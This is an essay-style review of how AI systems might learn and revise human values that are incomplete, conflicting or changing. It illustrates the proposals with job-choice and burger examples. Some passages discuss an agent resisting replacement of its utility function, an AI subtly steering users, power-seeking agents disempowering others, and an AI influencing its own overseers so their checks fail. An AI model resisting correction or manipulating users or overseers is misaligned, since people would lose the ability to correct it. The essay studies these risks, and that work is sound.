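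Gambles raise a further difficulty. Suppose Ines's present job, C, scores 2.5 on both functions. She prefers neither A nor B to C, because each scores higher on one function and lower on the other. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 3 on both functions, so the set ranks the toss above C. Lederman objects to such results because Ines will end up with A or B, and she prefers neither to C. To rule them out, he proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, which says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

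Lederman proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Every ranking by a set of utility functions satisfies independence, so he develops a theory that weakens independence. Anyone who keeps using a set of utility functions has to accept that a machine could justify tossing a coin to decide which of the two other jobs to move Ines to, even though it couldn't justify moving her to either one directly.

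### Money pumps

The best-known argument against incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose Ines's assistant has secured A+ for her and may accept any swap that doesn't give her something worse than she has.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A+. Neither is better, so the assistant may accept.
2. The trader offers A in exchange for B. Neither is better, so the assistant may accept again.
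3. The trader offers A+ in exchange for A and a small fee. If the fee lowers both scores by 0.5, A+ is still worth 4.5 and 2.5, compared with 4 and 2 for A, so the assistant accepts.

Ines has the job she started with but has paid the fee, and the trader can begin again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Gustafsson uses this kind of money pump to defend completeness, then uses completeness to argue for the other axioms of expected utility theory.

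They also report a reply from Thornley, which Petersen has made precise. An agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. At the second step, the assistant remembers that it gave up A+, so it refuses A, which is worse, and keeps B. Petersen's rule keeps agents with incomplete preferences safe from money pumps.

The rule makes the right choice depend on the past. An assistant that began with B could accept A, while one that gave up A+ to get B must refuse it. Gustafsson's argument excludes this by assuming that only what lies ahead should matter. Broome finds some dependence on the past natural. He thinks that choosing B over A+ is already a decision against anything worse than A+, and that Ines can later reverse that decision without being irrational if she disowns her earlier choice.

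In practice, the assistant needs a record of everything done on Ines's behalf. If one assistant exchanges A+ for B and another, without a record of that exchange, exchanges B for A, Ines ends up worse off even though both followed the rule.

A money pump could at most show that incomplete preferences are irrational or risky, not that Ines's preferences are complete. A designer could protect her by having the assistant fill in the missing rankings, but the assistant would then be acting on preferences she doesn't have.

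### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical resources, should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He relies on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The simplest of these comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate it with four populations, where a welfare level of 3 or less means a life barely worth living.

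| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
| Q | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million more at 1 |
| R | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Four plausible conditions compare them.

- P is at least as good as S, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.
- S is better than R, because everyone is equal in both and better off in S.
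- R is at least as good as Q, because an equal population is at least as good as one with a few people very well off and enough others worse off.
- Q is no worse than P, because raising everyone's welfare and adding lives worth living does not make things worse.

In a complete ranking, "no worse" means "at least as good", so P would have to be better than itself. Any utility function must therefore violate at least one condition. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people doesn't avoid the conflict, because their judgements about pairs of outcomes contain it too. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that rejects a particular condition while people disagree so much about which one to reject. He recommends uncertain objectives instead.

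One option is to leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that this must affect at least two of the conditions. If the AI left only P and S unranked, the other three conditions would still imply that S is better than P. So the AI also has to leave at least one of the other three pairs unranked.

The other approach is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, the corresponding minimum is 1/n. The AI could act when one option is more likely to be best than any other by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

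Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives generally won't. Incompleteness alone may offer little protection, since more power can score higher on every function in the set. If controlling more resources raises the scores on both u1 and u2, taking control ranks above leaving it to others.

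### Uncertain or indeterminate?

Eckersley's two proposals fit different views of what the theorem means. He notes that one can justify the probabilities by holding that a correct complete ranking exists but is unknown. In that case, at least one of the four conditions is false, and the uncertainty is about which. Some philosophers reject the first condition, accepting that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any population of excellent ones, and they can keep a single utility function. Leaving pairs unranked fits the view that those pairs have no correct ranking.

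The theorem is compatible with both views because it excludes only the combination of the four conditions with a complete and transitive ranking. Giving up completeness doesn't fully preserve the conditions, since the first requires P to be at least as good as S, and an AI that leaves the two unranked doesn't satisfy it. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", but the term means only that the ranking doesn't contradict the condition.

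A related argument gives some independent support for indeterminacy. Derek Parfit described a series of populations, each much larger than the last but with slightly worse lives. If every step is an improvement, an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Andersson and Hsieh explain that parity could block this conclusion if two neighbouring populations were on a par, but they would have to remain on a par however large the second became. Usually, a big enough improvement to one of two options on a par makes it the better one, just as a huge raise would persuade Ines to take job A. Chang concedes that such persistent parity is generally implausible but thinks it may occur in this case.

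These arguments are about which populations are better, but Ines's own values may be less orderly than either view allows. If she accepts all four of Arrhenius's conditions, her judgements run in a circle, which a set of utility functions can't represent because every ranking it produces is transitive. An AI that learned from her would have to treat one of her judgements as a mistake or leave some of the populations unranked. Eckersley thinks machines should allow for the possibility that a person is torn between objectives that can't be traded off. But if Ines is sure of all four judgements, leaving some populations unranked also misrepresents what she thinks.

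## Which designs keep human values open to revision?

If people's values can change, conflict or leave options unranked, designers can plan for an AI's picture of those values to change too. CEV was an early plan of this kind, because people could use it to replace the procedure itself. Later proposals differ in what they leave open and in who may change it. A good test for them is Carroll and colleagues' example of a user who asks her assistant to refuse any fast food she orders and later tells it to order a burger. We can call her Mara and suppose she made the first request on a Sunday, after seeing her doctor, and the second on a Thursday night, after a long workday.

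### Relearning on a schedule

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) designs an agent that periodically replaces its own utility function. He asks whether we would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that future generations will not want an AI to serve our values either.

At first, the agent only observes while safe substitutes act in its place. It begins to act once it has an accurate model of the world and the people in it. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to a simulated version of each living person, who explores it and scores it between 0 and 1. The agent combines the scores, with extra weight on raising low ones, and chooses the actions whose futures score best over time.

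The simulated people judge the future by the values that people hold now, even if that future is decades away. Hibbard chose this so that the agent would gain nothing by making people easier to please. For the same reason, the agent can't raise its score by creating new people who like everything. A person it expects to die stays in the average as a 0, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by letting dissatisfied people die. Hibbard then has the agent relearn everyone's values from time to time, perhaps at every step.

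How often the agent relearns can determine what happens to Mara. Suppose the agent considers only her and gives equal weight to tonight and each of the next three months.

| When the agent last learned Mara's values | Choice | Tonight | Each later month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Order | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Sunday | Refuse | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Thursday night | Order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
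| Thursday night | Refuse | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

An agent that last learned Mara's values on Sunday refuses to order the burger, while one that relearns them at every step orders it. More frequent relearning gives her moods more influence relative to her past self.

An agent that maximises its current utility function also has a reason to prevent that function from being replaced. Hibbard proves that, under certain conditions, such agents will not choose to change their utility functions. He answers that the agent doesn't choose the replacement, because the program carries it out however it scores under the current function. But the agent might still try to stop Mara's values from changing, or get someone else to alter the program. Hibbard therefore proposes a later version that learns from its own history how much its actions are worth, so that it doesn't expect values to stay constant. He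 concedes that he has no proof that this version would keep to its purpose as it developed, and recommends estimating the chance of failure and reducing it.

The later version also includes a check against manipulation. The strictest form of this check gives the agent a utility of zero if people come to rate the results of its actions more highly than they did just before it acted. This would stop an AI from gaining utility by getting people to approve of whatever it had done. But it would also penalise the assistant for a refusal that Mara resented on Thursday and was grateful for by Sunday.

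Hibbard supports the design with equations and arguments. He says nobody could compute the equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so any real version would have to approximate them.

### Building values out of partial preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't reveal a person's reward function. Armstrong later proposed that an AI should construct one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inference, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of combining preferences.

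The process starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, as when someone wishes she were rich rather than poor. The AI finds these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, and weights each preference by its strength. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the next step, in which the AI sorts the preferences into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. It then combines them into a utility function, working from the top level down and updating its procedure after each level.

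Suppose Mara's craving for a burger has an average weight of 5, but this varies by about 3 depending on how the AI asks. Her wish to protect her health has a weight of 3 and her wish to keep to her plans has a weight of 1, and neither varies. If the AI adds the weights, eating the burger wins 5 to 4. But Mara may also want her cravings to count for less. If that preference lowers the craving's weight by 2, refusing wins 4 to 3. Or she may think the AI should trust unstable preferences less. If the AI subtracts the variation, the craving's weight falls to 2 and refusing wins 4 to 2.

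*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot dislikes seeing objects move along a conveyor belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. The method fills this gap by giving both groups of situations the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive values, which makes little sense for a robot that dislikes all movement there. These values disappear only because the robot also prefers to count nothing but the bins. Without that preference, the method would have made an arbitrary convention part of the robot's values.

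An AI that has to construct a person's values has a reason to keep asking questions. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes someone who tells an AI that she wants money and, when it checks, says she is sure. The paper warns that an AI that assumes she knows her true reward function may then devote itself to making her rich. An AI that has to construct her values would ask more, such as whether she would still want money if she could buy nothing with it and everyone despised her. This contrast is too sharp, since an AI could believe she has a true reward function and still treat her answer as an unreliable guide to it. But the example does show why asking Mara "Are you sure?" on Thursday night would achieve little.

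If the weights are wrong, the constructed values will be wrong too. In a comment on the toy model, one reader points out that people struggle to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not notice the inconsistency. For example, Mara might rate both her craving and her fear of a heart attack as 9 out of 10.

Mara might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that many people would reject a machine's account of what they really prefer, and he suggests involving them in the construction. He also tentatively suggests that if the designers were confident the function was safe, the AI might subtly steer people towards accepting it. Steering people would sacrifice much of the openness that makes the proposal attractive. Armstrong could reply that Mara's dislike of being steered is itself a preference that the construction should weigh. Still,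 most of the revision happens before the function is finished. He wants a utility function partly because it tends to stay the same when an AI modifies itself, and he finds it difficult to leave room for moral growth afterwards.

### Standards that fit a role

Hibbard and Armstrong both give the AI a utility function to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, even for an AI that has measured them well. They call the opposing view preferentism, which holds that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible, and with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

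Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that, for a single person such as Mara, this treats her preferences as complete, unchanging, and independent of her circumstances and of other people. When Mara's preferences differ between Sunday and Thursday, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. Expected utility theory can't settle this, because it covers how to pursue preferences consistently, not which preferences are acceptable.

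Combining many people's preferences creates further problems. People may get more of what they want by misreporting their preferences. The data may also record how people apply a particular standard rather than what they prefer overall. For example, if a developer asks a rater which of two replies is less harmful, she may pick a dull refusal that she would never want for herself. A program that treats her answer as an overall preference will wrongly model her as liking dull refusals.

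Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. For other uses, they propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Different systems would follow different standards, so nobody would have to align one powerful AI with the preferences of all humanity.

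The assistant then has to know what a good assistant owes someone who asked for help keeping a resolution, rather than which of Mara's requests expresses her true preference. People might agree, for example, that it should wait an hour, remind her why she asked for help, and then place the order if she still wants it. They might agree on a stricter rule for an assistant that a heart clinic provides. If users found the reminders humiliating, they could ask to renegotiate.

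Großmann objects to proposals of this kind. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Restaurants, for example, have a stake in what Mara's assistant does, and someone has to decide how much say they get.

Moving the problem could still be progress. People who disagree about how to live often agree about how a person in some role should behave, which is why patients of different faiths can accept the same rules on medical consent. This helps less when people disagree about the role itself, as in Mara's case. Some think a good assistant does what its user says, and others think it protects the user from decisions she has asked it to prevent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad critical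 review and a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one part of it.

### Limits on how an AI may change people

An assistant can use its role's standards to decide how to treat Mara as she is, but months of conversation may also change what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat this change as the main thing to control. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence their users' preferences, so designers should govern that influence instead of hoping to eliminate it. Their evidence includes a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

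Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Mara's craving belongs to the first layer and her diet to the second. If she also sees herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, that belongs to the third.

Their model resembles a DR-MDP, in which an AI's actions can change a person's state of mind, but it also tracks Mara's beliefs separately from her preferences and separates what the AI does from how its designers have arranged the interaction. Showing her photographs of burgers before asking what she wants for dinner would be part of the arrangement. The AI tries to increase its estimate of her well-being within five constraints.

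- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers of her preferences stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she doesn't regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it tries to keep her options open.

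The first constraint favours helping Mara keep to her diet. The fourth rules out letting her come to believe that burgers are good for her heart. The fifth could support either choice. Refusing takes away an option tonight, but ordering every time might damage her health and leave her with fewer options later.

The second constraint has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because an AI could meet it by changing Mara until she regretted nothing. Here the limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, so the details of that limit matter.

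Kanwal and Tran measure influence at each step as the distance between the preferences they expect under the AI's policy and those they expect under the baseline. They limit both the distance at each step and the total across steps. Suppose Mara would normally want fast food on 50% of evenings, and her assistant's encouragement permanently reduces this to 40%. The distance is then 0.1 every week. If the limit on the total is 0.5, the policy passes for five weeks and fails in the sixth, although nothing new has happened to her. Over a long enough period, a fixed limit on the total forbids any lasting influence, including influence that she welcomes.

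The limit at each step is meant to control how quickly preferences shift, but it caps how far they have moved from the baseline. With a limit of 0.3, the AI could move Mara's preferences by 0.3 overnight but not by 0.4 over ten years. Designers could correct this by limiting how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

Neither change would tell them which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it might be what a human tutor would do. They concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves something like addiction. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore helps decide whether steering Mara away from burgers counts as excessive influence. Kanwal and Tran reply that their constraints are not the only correct ones, and that the framework makes such choices explicit so that people can examine them. That would be better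 than hiding the choices in a reward function, but designers and institutions would still make most of them. The framework is a formal sketch, and Kanwal and Tran do not test whether a designer could measure any of these quantities in a real user.

### Negotiating values in use

Users could also do some of the revising themselves. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 people who use language models as research assistants how they would like to take part. The participants first kept a diary of model replies that didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, they then discussed which values were at risk and designed ways to respond, using pictures and interface parts as prompts.

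The participants mostly described misalignment as unexpected replies, failed tasks or social breakdowns, and less often as violations of abstract ethical principles. They proposed maps and sliders for understanding and adjusting what a model does. Some also wanted the option of responding by not using the model at all.

Mara's assistant might explain each refusal and give her a slider that runs from "hold me to my plans" to "do what I ask now". She could then change how it treats her without waiting for a developer. But she could also move the slider on Thursday night, when she is least likely to want the help she asked for on Sunday. The assistant could let her lock the slider on Sunday, but her earlier self would then control her later one, which is the conflict the slider was meant to settle.

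Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their personal academic networks and had them imagine new features without using a working system. The study therefore gives designers ideas to test, but no evidence that negotiation leads to better behaviour or that people would keep doing it after the novelty wore off.

### Targets that people set in advance

If standards keep changing, a developer could excuse almost any behaviour by saying the standard had changed. Großmann raises a related concern that people can call any bad outcome "unintended" after it has happened. He argues that they should judge alignment against a target fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. In his example, an AI invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, that would not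 show that the AI had been misaligned when it invented them.

Großmann denies that human values supply a unique, static target, so on his view somebody has to choose one. Suppose Mara and her assistant's developer agree on Sunday that it will refuse fast-food orders until 24 hours after she withdraws her instruction. If it orders the burger on Thursday night, it misses the target even if she enjoys the meal and suffers no harm, whereas refusing meets the target even if she then has an accident while driving to the restaurant. They could revise the target on Friday, but this wouldn't change how they should judge what the assistant did on Thursday.

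They could equally have chosen "follow the user's latest instruction" as the target, and the assistant would then have met it by ordering. A test can show whether the assistant met either target, but not which target was better. Großmann accepts this, and says that managing competing objectives requires people to keep making normative choices.

He also doubts that tests can establish as much as developers might hope. He accepts that a system can achieve a narrow, well-specified objective under restricted conditions, but argues that developers can't reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use. Even an assistant that fails only once in 100,000 requests will fail a thousand times in 100 million.

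This creates a trade-off for Mara. "Refuse orders from the restaurants on this list" is easy to test, but the assistant could follow it and still order her a burger from a supermarket. "Help Mara eat well" is closer to what she wanted on Sunday, but people might disagree about whether the assistant had done it. Großmann critiques how people think about alignment and does not propose a design, so he has no system to test.

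### Documents that developers rewrite

Some developers state their targets in prose. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies have revised their documents since first publishing them. In Constitutional AI, one of the methods that Großmann discusses, developers use written principles like these to generate the feedback that trains a model.

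A document of this kind has to cover millions of users, so it can't describe Mara's values, but it can specify how the assistant should treat conflicting instructions. Suppose the rule is to follow the user's latest instruction unless she gave an earlier one to restrain herself. The assistant would then refuse to order the burger. If many users complained that they felt trapped, the developer could add an exception for people who confirm the order twice. Every user would get the exception, including those the refusals had helped. Editing the document wouldn't change a model already trained on the old version, so the developer would also have to retrain the model or give it the new text in some other way.

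People can read a sentence, quote it and argue for a different one, which gives prose an advantage over a learned reward function. But the model still has to decide whether Mara's Sunday request was an attempt to restrain herself or just a passing remark. Großmann counts written principles among the imperfect proxies that developers train on, because they may not capture what people intended. Someone therefore has to test the model's behaviour as well as read the document.

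A more serious worry is that the company decides what the document says. Mara can complain, but she has no vote. Defenders can answer that a company can consult the public before making changes, and that publication lets outsiders hold the company to what it wrote. Both would help, but neither gives users authority over the text. The proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give that authority to the people affected, and a company could use its document to record whatever standards they agreed on.

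### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What the AI learns | What people can revise | Who revises it | Support so far | Mara's burger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning (Hibbard) | How people now score possible futures | The whole utility function | The program, by relearning people's values | Equations and arguments | Depends on when it last relearned her values |
| Construction (Armstrong) | Partial preferences and their weights | The weights, mostly before the function is finished | Mara, through her preferences about preferences, and the designers of the method | A worked toy example | Depends on how much her craving counts |
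| Agreed norms (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | The standards of its role | The standards | The people affected | Philosophical arguments | Perhaps a reminder and a delay, then the order |
| Governing change (Kanwal and Tran) | Her well-being and how her preferences develop | The constraints and the baseline | Designers and institutions | A formal sketch | Depends on the limits and the baseline |
| Negotiation in use (Arzberger and colleagues) | What users tell it as they use it | How it behaves towards each user | Mara | Workshops with 12 people | Depends on her settings that night |
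| Stated targets (Großmann) | How to meet a chosen target | The target, for future actions | Whoever sets it | A critique, with no design to test | Depends on the target set on Sunday |
| Developers' documents | General written principles | The text | The developer | In use, but whether models follow the text needs separate tests | Depends on the rule for conflicting instructions |

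## Do revisable designs still rest on something fixed?

Designs that let people's values change still keep something fixed. Hibbard's program always relearns utility functions by the same method, and Kanwal and Tran apply the same constraints to every change in Mara's preferences. Perhaps designers who give up a fixed value function only end up with another one elsewhere in the design. One argument for this is mathematical and covers every possible system. Another starts from the need to distinguish a change of mind from manipulation.

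### A function for every policy

Take any policy, including one for an assistant that changes its picture of Mara's values every week. Now consider whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens and everything the assistant does. We can define a function over them:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history follows the policy, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function U gives an assistant the highest possible score, 1, whenever it follows its policy. An assistant that always follows its policy then maximises U. Since U never changes, even an assistant that revises its values has a fixed utility function in this sense. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes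 the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function that rates it highest.

The argument is valid but proves very little. Suppose the assistant either orders or refuses a burger on each of three evenings, and nothing else varies. Each of the eight possible sequences maximises a function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the others. Learning that the assistant maximises some function over histories therefore rules out none of them. The same method produced the degenerate explanations of Ines's second slice of cake.

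U doesn't help a designer either, because it only restates the policy. To write U down, she must already know what the assistant should do on Thursday night, and if she decides that it should wait an hour before ordering, she has to write a different U. Calling U "fixed" is like saying that a woman who joins a religion at thirty and leaves it at fifty has had one unchanging outlook all her life, defined as whatever outlook she had at each age.

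The claim has more content if the function can depend only on outcomes. Suppose the assistant can get Mara either a burger or a salad on Friday. If she has changed her mind after a long talk with her doctor, it orders the burger. If she would want a burger only because the assistant had sent her pictures of burgers all week, it doesn't send the pictures, and she eats the salad. No function of her meals alone accounts for both choices unless it scores the two meals equally. The function also has to cover how she came to want the burger, which is what designers of revisable systems are trying to settle.

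In an online debate about this result, one participant replied that training favours some functions over others. Training that rewards later outcomes will penalise an AI that falls for a money pump, so a trained AI will tend to act as if it ranked outcomes. That is plausible, but it is a claim about training and doesn't follow from the existence of U. It also concerns the AI's aims, and an AI could have a settled ranking of outcomes even if the people it serves have none.

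### Putting values into the state

A more promising version of the formal argument uses one reward function that depends on the person's current values. Carroll and colleagues consider a designer who includes the person's state of mind in the state of the world. A single function then assigns a reward to every combination of the person's state of mind and the rest of the world, and a change in values is treated as a change in the state of the world.

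When the AI first shows Bob conspiracy theories, natural Bob scores the step at −100, and the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores it at 100. The single function has to assign the step one number, which could be −100, 100 or their average of 0. Recording both states of mind doesn't determine which number is right.

Carroll and colleagues think the most natural reading is to use Bob's state of mind at the start of the step. But that is the real-time objective, under which the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has three or more steps. The other reading doesn't help the designer, because it leaves open whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues prefer to keep a separate reward function for each state of mind, so that someone can object now to a future in which an AI manipulates her and she is happy about it.

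Carroll and colleagues prove that a single fixed reward function can express any decision the designer makes about this. Their proof sets the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where the reward is the score for the whole history. The result achieves little because the designer still has to supply that score.

### Telling learning from manipulation

The other argument is harder to answer. An assistant that accepts every change in Mara's values can't distinguish between what she learned from her doctor and what it talked her into. Its designer therefore needs a rule for which changes to accept, and that rule looks like a higher-level value function that evaluates changes in values instead of meals.

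Some proposals seem to have a fixed function at this higher level. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* considers AIs whose aims develop over time. It recommends designing a "meta-function" that guides those aims to an equilibrium where the AI's behaviour fits human values, so human values are still the target even if the AI's aims change.

Kanwal and Tran also let human preferences change. But the AI in their model tries to increase R*, which they define as the person's "true experienced well-being" over the course of the interaction, including both how well her life goes and how far it satisfies her preferences. They accept that nobody can observe R* directly, but like the true reward in inverse reward design, it exists by definition. They no longer assume that one fixed function captures Mara's preferences, but they still assume that one captures how well things go for her as those preferences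 change.

Kanwal and Tran's constraint on inner conflict also depends on a judgement about which values should be revised. In one of their examples, someone works to support her family, but the extra work undermines her commitment to them. They suggest revising the goal of earning so that it serves that commitment again. But their formula only adds up the disagreement between her layers of preference over time. Persuading her to care less about her family would also reduce the total, although another constraint, such as the limit on influence, might rule that out.

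Revisable designs have difficulty finding a level of human judgment to treat as fixed. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggested that an AI could learn people's values in two stages. It would first learn how they want to live while they are still working out their values, which might include wanting safety, conversation and help with philosophical problems. It would then learn their full utility function only from lives of that kind. Another participant replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The first participant admitted that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too, and said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely.

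None of this proves there is a fixed value function at the top. Every revision may rely on some standard that stays the same during that revision, but it doesn't follow that one standard stays the same through all of them, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother. Mara might use her concern for her health to revise her view of burgers this year, and use her love of good food to revise her view of health next year.

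A rule about revisions also need not be a determinate value function. It can exclude some ways of changing without ranking the values people end up with, so it might allow Ines to put either family or work first. A designer can adopt a rule without claiming that it is the only correct one or that people already held it, but she still needs a reason for choosing it.

### What makes a change legitimate?

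In her 2023 series of online posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For her, a change's legitimacy depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good. This lets her avoid judging the new values by the old ones, or the old by the new. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it applies to the procedures of institutions.

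In Ammann's first example, a man who finds jazz boring suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. In her second, a woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so any moral difference must lie in the process. Ammann suggests that it lies in how far the person directs the change and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. In her third example, someone becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it. She finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

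The man's experience fits an idea that Ammann takes from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that a person can have a reason to pursue something while still only dimly grasping its value. So even before his taste changes, the man has a reason to listen. Without such a reason, his new taste might look irrational by his old values and rational by his new ones.

Readers of the series proposed difficult cases, such as antidepressants, which can change what someone cares about by altering her brain chemistry. That change seems legitimate if she chose to take them and understood their effects. Another reader compared some changes in values to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might approve of the crossing before and after, even though she couldn't turn back in the middle. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but kept her criterion because she thought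 giving it up risked much worse results. She accepted that the criterion would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

She presents the criterion as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. Those will be hard tests, because small children don't direct how they learn not to hit each other.

The meaning of "able to stop" is also unclear. The cult member may be free to walk out but no longer want to. If being able to stop includes being able to want to, a designer has to work out what the member would have wanted without the cult's influence, which is the same problem as working out what people would value if no AI had influenced them. The criterion also reflects a particular ideal of self-direction. Someone who thinks people should take their values from their elders might be more suspicious of the man who taught himself to love jazz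 than of a child who learned to love it from her grandmother.

### Fixing only the procedure

The fixed part of a revisable design can be a procedure, such as a waiting period, a public debate or a vote, chosen without deciding in advance which values it should produce. Constitutions with amendment rules work this way. Two very different results could both be legitimate, so the designer doesn't have to assume that people's values already determine one of them.

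A revision procedure can become entrenched. Suppose users can change an assistant's rules by a two-thirds vote, and 60% of them want a simple majority to be enough. Their proposal fails because it needs two thirds of the vote, even though it would pass under the rule they propose. The two-thirds rule may have suited whoever wrote it but no longer suit most of the people it governs. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this by letting CEV replace its own starting procedure, but any replacement must still pass that starting procedure.

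A procedure can also favour some results without mentioning them. When Ines heard one argument for putting family first and another against, she sided with whichever she heard last. A debate in which the argument for family always came last would push people like her towards staying at home.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never put it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while the others keep them afloat. If values work like this, no rule needs permanent authority over the others, because people can revise any value, including their rules for revising values, as long as they rely on the rest in the meantime.

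A participant in an online discussion of value learning describes moral reasoning in a similar way. He thinks people have no true utility function, so a machine can't become better at moral reasoning by attaching a stronger planner to one. It would have to improve people's preferences about their preferences, meaning their views on which inclinations are biases and which reasons are good. Mara's opinion that her late-night cravings should count for less is one such view. He would judge the machine by the standards people would use to recognise exceptionally good moral reasoning, such as careful deliberation and freedom from bias.

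Another participant, who agreed with much of this, replied that the proposal still amounts to finding the reasoner that scores highest by human standards and assuming its moral conclusions are correct. That would bring back a fixed function, one that ranks reasoners instead of outcomes, but only if the standards could not change. A reasoner chosen by today's standards might convince people that one of those standards was a prejudice, and they could then choose the next reasoner by better ones. The first participant conceded that the problem of how to build such a system is completely unsolved.

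*Democratizing Value Alignment* (Huang, Papyshev and Wong, 2024) proposes a method that also treats moral reasoning as a dynamic balancing process. The method is based on parallel constraint satisfaction, a type of model in which many considerations support or suppress one another and adjust together until they settle. No consideration has to be the foundation for the rest, but somebody or something has to set how strongly each affects the others.

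The drawback of revising everything piece by piece is that the values drift away from the original ones. Suppose a code of values has 20 clauses, and every year people replace one chosen at random. On average, about 36% of the original clauses remain after 20 years and about 8% after 50. People might approve of every replacement at the time, even if those who wrote the first code would have hated the resulting one.

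Drift from the first code can be an improvement, since the people who wrote it may have accepted slavery, but it can also make things worse. In a well-known thought experiment, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% more like a murderer. The first pill slightly weakens his objection to the second. He could guard against this by comparing each new version of himself with the original as well as with the previous one. But a society that applied this check strictly might never have moved far enough from its original values to abolish slavery.

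### Leaving the decision with people

Designers could also let people decide, case by case, which changes count, and build the system so that those people can correct it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which fits this approach. The design still fixes who may correct the system and requires that it not resist them. These rules don't describe anybody's values, so they don't depend on those values being settled. People can also use knowledge that the model lacks, such as the difference between showing Bob conspiracy theories and nudging Diana to exercise.

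An AI can influence the people who are supposed to correct it. Suppose five people oversee an assistant, and each has a 60% chance of noticing that it is changing its users' values in an unwelcome way. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice about 99% of the time. But if they all rely on the assistant and it affects them in the same way, they may all notice or all miss the change, in which case five overseers are no better than one. Keeping some of them away from the assistant would protect their independence, but they would know less about the system they were judging.

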